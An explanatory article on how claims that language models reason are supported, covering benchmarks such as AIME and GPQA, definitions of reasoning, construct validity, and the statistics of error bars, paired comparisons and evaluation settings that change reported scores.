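# Reporting practices that make claims about language model reasoning credible or doubtful

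## What is being claimed when a language model is said to reason?

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. Since 2024, developers have marketed some language models as "reasoning models". They support the label with test scores, comparisons with other models, and samples of the text a model writes while it works on a problem. Whether this evidence justifies the label depends partly on how it was gathered and reported, and partly on what "reasoning" means, which researchers disagree about.

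### From text prediction to a test score

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often parts of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", after which "deserved" or "expected" should have a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. The software around the model draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this step, called sampling, produces a whole answer.

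A setting called temperature controls how strongly random sampling favours likely tokens. The model gives each token i a raw score z_i, and the software sets the token's probability to exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j, where T is the temperature. If there are only two tokens and their raw scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring token is chosen 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%. At any temperature above zero, the same model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on another.

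A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the answer can depend on steps the model has already written. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) describes two stages, in which the model generates a reasoning trace r from the question x, then an answer y from both x and r. The overall probability of an answer is therefore a sum over all possible traces, p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r). Each attempt at the question samples one of these traces.

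Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, counts as the earliest. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes the usual training. The model first learns the format from worked solutions that people wrote. Then, in reinforcement learning, it produces its own solutions, and training makes the kinds that earn a reward more likely. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human judgements of quality or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks the result. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training favours any text that tends to end in a right answer, whether or not a reader would accept that text as an argument.

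A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which usually awards one point if the final answer matches a key and none otherwise. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reprints a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The letters A to L are randomly split into six pairs. Each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter "word", and the six words are then listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. Of the 10,395 possible pairings, 1,920 qualify, so the probability is 128/693. The required answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator, 821. The scoring software checks only this number, so a response that ends in 821 earns the point whether its counting is careful or muddled.

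The share of questions a model gets right with one attempt each goes by the name pass@1. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k. A few tests recur in claims about reasoning:

- AIME, the examination just mentioned, is an American high-school competition with 30 questions a year. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* places them between 2 and 6 on a ten-point scale of difficulty for such competitions.
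- MATH-500 has 500 competition problems from a larger collection called MATH.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, at graduate level.
- FrontierMath has hundreds of mathematics problems, which run from undergraduate to research level.
- Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts in many academic fields, according to the University of Sydney (2026).
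- ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzles. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes them as novel tasks that leave little room for prior knowledge. Its second version has 120 tasks in each evaluation set.

A single question on AIME moves a score by 3.3 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam it moves the score by 0.04.

### Five claims that rest on one number

Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 90% on this year's AIME. The most modest reading is that the model solved 27 of the 30 problems under the test conditions. The score is enough to support that reading if the developer also states those conditions. Nwadike and colleagues ask for at least the prompt format, the temperature, the number of attempts, the maximum output length and any tools the model could use. A claim about AIME-style problems in general also requires an estimate of how much the score might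 vary by chance.

Developers often go on to say that the model beats a rival. The two scores support this claim only if both models were tested under the same conditions and the gap between the scores is wider than chance would produce. If the rival scored 87%, one question lower, in another laboratory's set-up, that is very little evidence that the model is better.

Many readers will also conclude that the model worked the answers out. The score alone can't establish this, because AIME questions and solutions circulate online after the contest and may have entered the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Testing the claim requires questions whose answers could not have been in that data. A team of mathematicians built a small test of this kind in early 2026. *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (Columbia News, 2026) reports that they devised ten problems with no published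 solutions and kept their own solutions off the internet while they tested several leading models on them.

Developers often print the model's chain of thought next to its score. A reader who sees the counting argument set out line by line naturally takes it for a record of how the model arrived at 821, which is a claim about what caused the answer. A correct derivation shows that the steps are valid, but not that they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing this by altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as it should. If someone changes the count of 1,920 in the model's working to 1,820 and the model still concludes 821, the working is poor evidence of how it got there.

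Finally, people use low scores to argue that a model cannot do something. But a model that can do the task may still be marked wrong, for example because the output limit cut its work short, the answer key is mistaken, or the software did not recognise the form of a correct answer. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran into formatting trouble when they compared their rankings of models with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. The average correlation between the two sets of rankings was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, which match free-text answers against a fixed label. The lower figure is probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples, which show a model the expected answer format, and theirs did not. Only three models appeared in both studies, so the figures are rough.

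Before claiming that a model can't do a task, researchers need to try several set-ups, check the questions and repeat the attempts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which repeated trials showed that the best results came from outputs the models rarely produced. The models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any given attempt.

### Reasoning as search, or as success on new problems

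Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search for a connection between the concepts in the input and those in the output, by way of intermediate concepts. In their formal version, a system starts from an input x and moves through a series of states, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on. It chooses each operation f based on its current state and halts at the first state that satisfies a stopping condition, H(x, s_k) = 1. Both the sequence of operations and its length therefore depend on the problem. For example, someone looking for a lost computer file decides which folder to open next based on what they found in the last one, and stops when they find the file. A program that performs the same five operations on every input does not reason in this sense, even if its answers are good.

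The chain of thought is central to the definition. Nwadike and colleagues rely on theoretical work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, which suggests that a single pass through a model, because its depth is fixed, cannot in general carry out computations whose depth must grow with the input. Writing intermediate tokens removes this limit. In an idealised setting, a model allowed to write t(n) intermediate tokens for an input of length n can simulate any t(n)-step computation on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

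Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from two other ways of reaching a right answer, memorization and comprehension. Memorization is the near-exact reproduction of previously seen text, and it tends to fail when the wording changes. Their example is a question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never come across the term "appeal to ignorance" cannot derive it. Comprehension, as they use the term, is association between tokens that survives rewording. Asked where Sammy might go to be where the people are, a model can choose "populated areas" over "the desert" because "populated areas" is associated with "where the people are", without any intermediate steps. Reasoning covers the remaining cases, such as the problem of the twelve letters.

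These categories are clear in principle but hard to apply, because they describe what happens inside a system while the examples are questions. Nwadike and colleagues sort the questions by inspection and do not test how any particular model reaches its answers. As they point out when discussing contamination, a question that requires search from one model may require only recall from another that has seen it.

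Their remedy is to grade claims by the evidence behind them. A report that gives only final answers is Level 0, which is evidence of task performance. Including the chain of thought raises it to Level 1, which is still weak evidence because nobody has tested the text. Level 2 requires checking the steps, by software where possible. They suggest reporting both the average share of steps that pass and the share of solutions in which every step passes. A ten-step solution with one wrong step contributes 0.9 to the average but doesn't count as fully valid. Level 2 establishes only validity, so they recommend adding the intervention test for faithfulness where feasible.

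Other researchers think these requirements are too strict and that reliable success on new problems is enough. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats generalization, the ability to solve problems that never appeared in training, as the core of reasoning. Kempt and Lavie go further and argue that reasoning can be "purely behavioral". On their view, a system is reasoning if it imitates the process of thinking a problem through and thereby solves problems and corrects its own mistakes, even if it understands nothing. They concede that the result is brittle, but add that most people also rely on habit and experience most of the time, without a grasp of first principles.

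Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about general intelligence in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. They observe that people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and they ask for machines to be judged the same way, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. In the comments on that post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the old objection that a large enough look-up table could produce all the right outputs, yet no one would call it intelligent. He argued that inferring intelligence from behaviour is an inference to the best explanation, which must take into account everything known about how the behaviour was produced.

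Maudlin's objection works against defining intelligence as behaviour, but has less force against using behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Maudlin grants that a table covering every possible question would be larger than the visible universe, so stored answers cannot explain why a real model succeeds on problems that nobody had solved before. Subtler shortcuts might still explain it, and ruling them out takes work. In practice, the two camps differ over how much evidence to demand. Those who look only at behaviour must show, beyond a score, that the problems were new and the success reliable. Nwadike and colleagues also want the steps checked.

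*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) takes the more radical position that the word does not fit language models at all. Common definitions of reasoning require logic and system, Højer argues, whereas a language model is a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on a limited window of preceding text. Training fits those probabilities to data, and nothing in it enforces logical consistency. Højer prefers the term "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalizing from a sample. The argument is too broad, because any program with a limited memory is a Markov process under a suitable description, including programs that check mathematical proofs. More usefully for testers, Højer also suggests rewording a question without changing its logic and measuring how far the model's probabilities shift. They should hardly shift if the system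 follows the logic, though Højer holds that even this would show only that the model is stable.

### Does a reasoning test measure reasoning?

Psychologists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues examined the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a small language model reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, they recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it was scored and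 what its creators claimed.

Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks. Across the whole set, 78.2% of papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the papers rested on a widely agreed definition. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of papers, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some papers chose questions because they were easy to get, 12.3% exclusively and another 27.0% in part. Bean and colleagues use the AIME mathematics exam to show the danger in reusing questions. Contestants may not use calculators, so the setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a high score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

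The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it ends before newer tests such as Humanity's Last Exam were published.

Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K in detail. It is a collection of more than eight thousand school mathematics problems, which its creators presented as a probe of informal reasoning. To solve one, a model must read the story correctly, find the right sequence of operations and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer may come from a failure at any of the three steps. The creators gave their own model a calculator so that it would not have to do the arithmetic itself, but they did not build one into the benchmark, and later users could test with or without it. Bean and colleagues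 judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics. The problem arises when someone cites the score as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

Desai and colleagues looked for the same weakness in benchmark scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight with unusable results, and tested whether benchmarks labeled "reasoning" rank models more like one another than like benchmarks labeled "knowledge". They generally do not, and the rankings often agree as closely across the two labels as within them. The researchers then used right and wrong answers to individual questions to compare predictions based on one underlying ability per model with predictions based on a separate ability for each benchmark. Using separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of two reasoning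 benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. By this measure, a reasoning benchmark differs no more from a knowledge benchmark than from another reasoning benchmark.

Two abilities can rise together and still be distinct, just as height and vocabulary both increase as children grow. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single dimension of general ability may drive scores on many tests at once, and their analysis does not remove its effect. Their result therefore does not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in language models, but it does mean that a higher score on a "reasoning" benchmark does not by itself show that reasoning improved.

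## How much of a benchmark score is chance?

A benchmark score can also rise without any change to the model. Suppose a model gets half the questions right on average on a 30-question test, with some questions easy for it and others nearly hopeless. Two runs of the same model will give different scores about 87% of the time. Most of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed don't show whether a reported gain is larger than such chance differences.

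### Luck in the questions and luck in the answers

The usual measure of chance in a score is its standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score that unlimited data would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate it for language models. Miller treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a very large pool of similar questions. The benchmark score is then an estimate of the model's average score on the whole pool, which is what readers want to know.

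If a model answers a share p of the pool correctly, a single answer worth 1 or 0 has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Nobody knows p, so researchers use the observed score in its place. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way should contain the true value of p.

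This formula combines luck in which questions ended up on the test with luck in how the model happened to answer them. To separate the two, Miller writes the score on question i as s_i = x_i + ε_i. Here x_i is the model's probability of getting that question right, and ε_i is the deviation on a particular attempt, which averages zero. Some questions are harder than others, so the probabilities have a variance of their own, Var(x). Attempts at any one question have a variance of x_i(1 − x_i). The two variances add up, and K runs of the test divide the part that comes from the attempts by K:

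Var(score) = [Var(x) + E(x(1 − x)) / K] / n

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of noise in a benchmark score: "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions, and "prediction noise", which comes from randomness in the model's answers. Adding questions reduces both, but running the model more times on the same questions reduces only the prediction noise.

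Suppose, as in Miller's example, that the model's probability of success on a question, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average score is then 50%, Var(x) is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With 30 questions and a single run, the variance of the score is (1/12 + 1/6) / 30 = 1/120, so the standard error is 9.1 percentage points. Ten runs would reduce it to 5.8 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 5.3, because knowing exactly how a model does on these 30 questions doesn't tell us exactly how it would do on another 30.

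A score of 50% from one run therefore has a 95% interval of about 32% to 68%. A reported gain of three points is a third of a standard error for a single run, and just over half a standard error with unlimited runs. These fractions overstate the evidence for a gain, because they ignore the standard error of the older model's score.

Researchers can easily understate the uncertainty by treating ten runs of 30 questions as 300 separate questions. Doing so gives a standard error of 2.9 points, half the correct figure. Miller warns against this because ten answers to the same question are not independent draws from the question pool.

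Some researchers look only at the spread between runs. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), a study of signals inside models that accompany reasoning, averages eight runs per benchmark and reports a standard deviation between runs below 5 points on AIME and below 2 on GPQA. It calls its results statistically reliable because the gains are well above these figures. But every run used the same questions, so the spread between runs doesn't measure data noise. In the 30-question example, averaging eight runs reduces the prediction noise to 2.6 points but leaves the data noise at 5.3. Wang makes the same criticism of the error bars on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work with fewer than 100 tasks.

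### Related questions and low temperatures

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, although this section has so far assumed that questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in the others, so its 2,500 answers contain less information than answers to 2,500 unrelated questions would.

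Miller recommends a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster, such as two questions about one passage, and s̄ is the average score. If a model tends to get such questions right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On results from Anthropic's own models, the correction raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which means its 2,500 questions were about as informative as 700 independent ones. Among reading tests, the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, but made little difference on RACE-H.

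Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get rid of prediction noise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its probabilities of success again range evenly from 0 to 1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, it always answers correctly where that probability was above one half and always incorrectly where it was below. This removes the prediction noise but triples Var(x), from 1/12 to 1/4. On 30 questions the standard error is 9.1 points, the same as for a single run at the original temperature, and extra runs can no longer reduce it.

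Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the probabilities range from 1/3 to 1, a temperature of zero raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, although the model is unchanged. Wang observed a similar shift between the two kinds of noise on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

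For tests with one-token answers, Miller suggests using the probability the model gives to the correct token as the score. This removes the prediction noise without changing the model. It doesn't work for reasoning models, which need repeated runs because their answers depend on a chain of thought that differs each time.

Setting the temperature to zero may not make a model's answers repeatable. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran every test 30 times. They compared 12 models and, separately, ten strategies for getting answers from one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, ranging from asking directly to searching through a tree of partial solutions. The six tasks included arithmetic puzzles, programming, science problems and Humanity's Last Exam. When they varied the temperature for some of the strategies, the scores spread about as widely at zero as at 0.7, and in several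 cases more widely. Possible causes include how providers batch requests and random choices within the strategies themselves, but the researchers did not test these.

Potatmitis and colleagues also broke down the variance in scores on individual questions. Differences between benchmarks, systems and questions explained most of it. Shifts that affected a whole run at once explained only 1.2% for strategies and 0.6% for models, and about a quarter remained unexplained. They attach great importance to this remainder, but much of it is probably ordinary prediction noise, because their breakdown has no separate term for chance variation in a single answer.

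### Comparing two models

Readers usually care more about whether one model beats another than about either model's exact score. If two models answer different sets of questions, the variances of their scores add, so the standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For two single runs in the 30-question example, this standard error is 12.9 points.

If both models answer the same questions, a hard question tends to hurt both, and much of its effect cancels out. The variance of the gap is then

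Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance between the two models' scores is larger when the models agree more on which questions are hard. In practice, researchers subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of the differences. This paired comparison requires no extra data.

The benefit depends on the number of runs. The table continues the example for two models whose success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across questions.

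| Standard error in percentage points, 30 questions | One run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 9.1 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Gap between models, different questions | 12.9 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| Gap between models, same questions | 10.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

Pairing helps little with one run of each model, because the two models' random slips are independent and do not cancel. The slips average out over many runs, and pairing then removes most of the remaining variation. By the usual standard, a gap is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which means it must exceed 1.96 standard errors. That is 21 points with one run of each model and 4.6 with unlimited runs, so a three-point gain is not significant in either case. For a three-point gain to be significant, the test would need about 1,500 questions with one run of each model, or about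 70 with unlimited runs.

Wang gives a similar calculation for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. The smallest gap that an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect is 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models gave unpaired intervals of about 7 points on either side of each HumanEval score. By that method, two models must differ by about 10 points to be distinguished, and many of the models compared in the report differ by less.

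Wang ran paired comparisons on more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. On most benchmarks, when each model answered each question once, the standard error of the gap between two models was close to √(p(1 − p) / n), the standard error of a single model's score. Readers can therefore roughly estimate it from just the score, p, and the number of questions, n. On a test of 500 questions with scores near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a gap under 4.4 points could easily be chance.

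Wang also found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, with around 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. On a set of 500 software repair tasks, it was about one sixth as large for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. Repeated runs therefore improve the precision of a comparison between similar models much more than the precision of either model's score.

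These regularities probably reflect how similar current models are, since developers train them on similar data with similar methods. The regularities don't hold on multiple-choice tests when models do little better than guessing, and Wang did not correct for clusters. A statistically significant gap may also be unimportant. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another has a 61% chance. Enough runs will establish the difference, but if each model answered every question many times and gave its most frequent answer, both would score 100%.

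Repeated trials also show how often a single run would give the wrong winner. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from more than one source, the best strategy in the study by Potatmitis and colleagues outscored its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model did so in 88%. Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) had already found that rankings of reasoning models shifted with the random seed. Rankings are more stable when the gap in scores is larger. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 76% over the six tasks, clearly ahead of the other 11 models, the best of which averaged 65%.

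### Error bars on small tests

The standard confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that researchers should not use it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. A model that solves 27 of 30 AIME problems gets an interval of 79% to 101%, although no score can exceed 100%. A model that solves all 30 gets a standard error of zero, although it could still fail on other problems.

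One study simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with known true accuracies, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. Intervals from the bootstrap, which redraws the test's own questions at random thousands of times to see how the score varies, also contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time.

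Two alternatives performed well. The Wilson interval, from 1927, includes every possible accuracy p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from p itself. For 27 right answers out of 30 it runs from 74% to 97%, and for 30 out of 30 from 89% to 100%. The Bayesian alternative starts by treating all accuracies between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S right answers out of N, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 30 out of 30 it runs from 89% to 99.9%.

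The Wilson interval is unsuitable when questions come in clusters or when two models answer the same questions. In the simulations of small tests, only Bayesian methods gave 95% intervals that contained the true value close to 95% of the time in these cases. Repeated tests are affected too, because ten answers to the same question also form a cluster.

Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian intervals were generally at least as accurate as the standard ones, even in simulations where models did much better or much worse than the even starting assumption implied. This addresses a common objection to Bayesian methods, that the result depends on the starting assumption. The researchers accept that the standard method works on tests with thousands of questions, but see no reason to prefer it there, because the alternatives are as easy to use.

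Wang accepts the bell-curve approximation for benchmarks with more than roughly 100 questions. At that size, the disputed 95% interval contains the true score 92.5% of the time, which is a smaller error than leaving out data noise or ignoring clusters of related questions. Bowyer and colleagues have the stronger argument on AIME, which has 30 questions and on which strong models score near the top.

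### Is the interest in these questions or in all questions like them?

Data noise is irrelevant if only the questions on the test matter. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. The first is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, and the second is performance on all similar questions.

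The choice can determine whether a result is significant. For benchmark accuracy, the standard error of a single run in the 30-question example is 7.5 points, not 9.1, and averaging more runs brings it toward zero. About 48 runs of each model would be enough to establish a three-point gain. The developer could truthfully say that the new model does better on these 30 problems, but would still have weak evidence that it does better on similar problems.

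Wang thinks a fixed set of questions is the right target only in special cases. One is a driving theory test with published questions, where the aim is to learn those answers. Another is a major open problem in mathematics, whose solution is valuable in itself. In other cases, people run a benchmark to learn about an underlying ability. A claim that a model has become better at reasoning is about such an ability, so its error bars should include data noise.

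If a model solved a famous open problem, nobody would object to the sample size of one, because the chance of solving it by luck is close to zero. Wang suspects that this intuition makes people too comfortable with very small tests of very hard tasks. Failure on such a task is expected, so we learn almost nothing from it. Once several models can solve some of the tasks, comparing the models requires the same statistics as any other test. Wang suggests looking at more than whether each answer is right, as a human interviewer does when considering how a candidate reached the answer.

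Benchmark developers write or collect questions by hand, often choosing ones that are convenient or that current models get wrong, rather than drawing them at random from the pool of similar questions. The standard error accounts for chance in a random draw but not for this selection bias, so it is best read as a minimum estimate of the score's uncertainty.

Keller and colleagues also used a more elaborate method to estimate generalized accuracy. They tested 22 leading models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a varied set of difficult tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). They then fitted a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. Because it used all 22 models' answers to estimate difficulty, the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simple averages. The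 narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions that evaluators can only partly check, such as how difficulty varies across questions.

Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work. The analysis also found differences between tasks with similar average scores. Models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. Some of the penguin questions were much harder than others. Answers to the same question varied more on "Formal Fallacies", so repeated runs would improve the estimate more for that task.

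### Right on average and right every time

If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt, it will get about 35% of questions (0.9¹⁰) right ten times in a row. If it instead always solves nine questions in ten and never solves the tenth, it will get 90% of them right ten times in a row. An average score of 90% is compatible with either result or anything in between.

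In the example with evenly spread probabilities and an average of 50%, the model would get 9% of questions right on all ten attempts. It would get 91% right at least once, which is its pass@10. A developer could honestly report 9%, 50% or 91%.

*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports three success rates for a system that operates Android phones. The system attempted 116 tasks three times each. It completed every task at least once, 98.0% of attempts on average, and 94.0% of tasks all three times. It must have failed each of the other seven tasks only once, since the average would otherwise be lower, so its failures were not concentrated in a few tasks.

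In November 2026, Google DeepMind built a benchmark around this distinction, described in *Humanity's First Exam*. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) point out that language models have reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students, yet leading models still make elementary mistakes. One of their questions asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 such prompts, in families of four closely related ones. A model gets full credit for a family only if it succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts.

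The test covered 18 models. The top five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and solved every family at least once, but their scores for consistent success ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. With only 136 families, the top score has a standard error of about two points, so the order of models with similar scores could change on another set of questions.

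Occasional independent slips would produce most of the drop from about 97% to about 86%, since a model that succeeds 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of succeeding four times in a row. The scores also do not show how often models fail on everyday simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and if a failure would strike people as absurd.

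These scores are also an uncertain guide to reasoning, because a model that misreads an image can give a wrong answer even if it reasons well. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more computation to reason with helped far less on visual tasks than on text and symbols.

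## Does a reported gain survive when both models are tested in the same way?

Error bars account for chance, but not for differences in test conditions. If a laboratory lets its own model write 32,000 tokens per question and cuts a rival off at 3,000, repeating the runs will not make the comparison fair. In 2025, researchers retested a series of published training methods under the same conditions and found that many of the reported gains shrank or disappeared.

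### What surrounds the model in a test

A score depends partly on the prompt, the text that accompanies each question. In a mathematics test, the prompt may include an instruction to put the final answer in a box so that the scoring software can find it. A chat template adds markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Developers train chat models on text with these markers, and they often do worse without them. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, may do better with the question alone.

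Besides the temperature, testers choose a sampling setting called top-p. With a top-p of 0.9, the software draws the next token from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. Testers also set an output limit, which stops the model after a fixed number of tokens. A reasoning model that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no credit for the question, even if it had nearly finished.

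Once the model has finished, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key. A program that requires the characters to match exactly will reject 0.5 where the key has 1/2. A better program checks whether the two expressions are equal in value. Evaluation packages supply defaults for many of these choices, so two laboratories using different packages may run different tests without realising it.

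*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the test settings behind the published AIME 2024 scores of 21 downloadable reasoning models. The developers had used seven evaluation packages, and some had written their own code. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of runs from 1 to 64.

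### Nine models, one change at a time

To find out how much these choices matter, Hochlehnert and colleagues varied them one by one on nine small models. Six had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One of these was R1-Distill, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training a small model on chains of thought from its large model R1. The other five started from this model and went through reinforcement learning. The remaining three models, a larger R1-Distill, S1.1 and OpenThinker, had about 7 billion parameters and had also learned from R1's chains of thought. The researchers tested the models on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and the 40 problems of AMC 2023, another American competition.

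Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a single model's scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC across 20 runs that differed only in the seed. They call a spread of 5 to 15 points a standard deviation, but the 15-point figure must be the gap between the best and worst runs, because independent answers to 30 questions cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Their averages became much steadier with ten runs, the minimum they recommend.

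Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 changed a single model's average score by as much as 15 points. Varying top-p over the same values changed scores by up to 8 points. Higher values of both settings generally gave better scores, though a higher temperature also made the runs less consistent.

Some of this variation is chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, an average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.6. The best and worst of 11 such averages would then typically differ by about 5 points even if the setting had no effect. A swing of 15 points is far too large to be chance alone. The evidence that top-p affects scores is weaker, since its largest swing among nine models was 8 points.

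Lower output limits reduced scores by cutting solutions short. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared prompts that gave the question with a mathematics instruction inside the model's chat template, in the template without the instruction, and with neither. Models trained to follow instructions did best with both the template and the instruction, and lost accuracy with neither.

With everything else held fixed, R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% on AIME in both of the evaluation packages tested, while S1.1 scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. Hochlehnert and colleagues say that scores generally differ by 1 to 2 points between packages. The 4.5-point gap for S1.1 is larger, but each of its scores is an average of only three runs, so the gap could be due to chance.

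Finally, they ran the same models with the same settings on five computing clusters with different processors and memory. AIME scores differed by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B, one of the small models, and by up to 6 points for R1-Distill-7B.

### Why a run at temperature zero is not repeatable

The choice of computer can change a language model's answer to a mathematics problem. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, traces this effect to rounding. Language models commonly run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The smallest number above 1 that it can store is about 1.0078.

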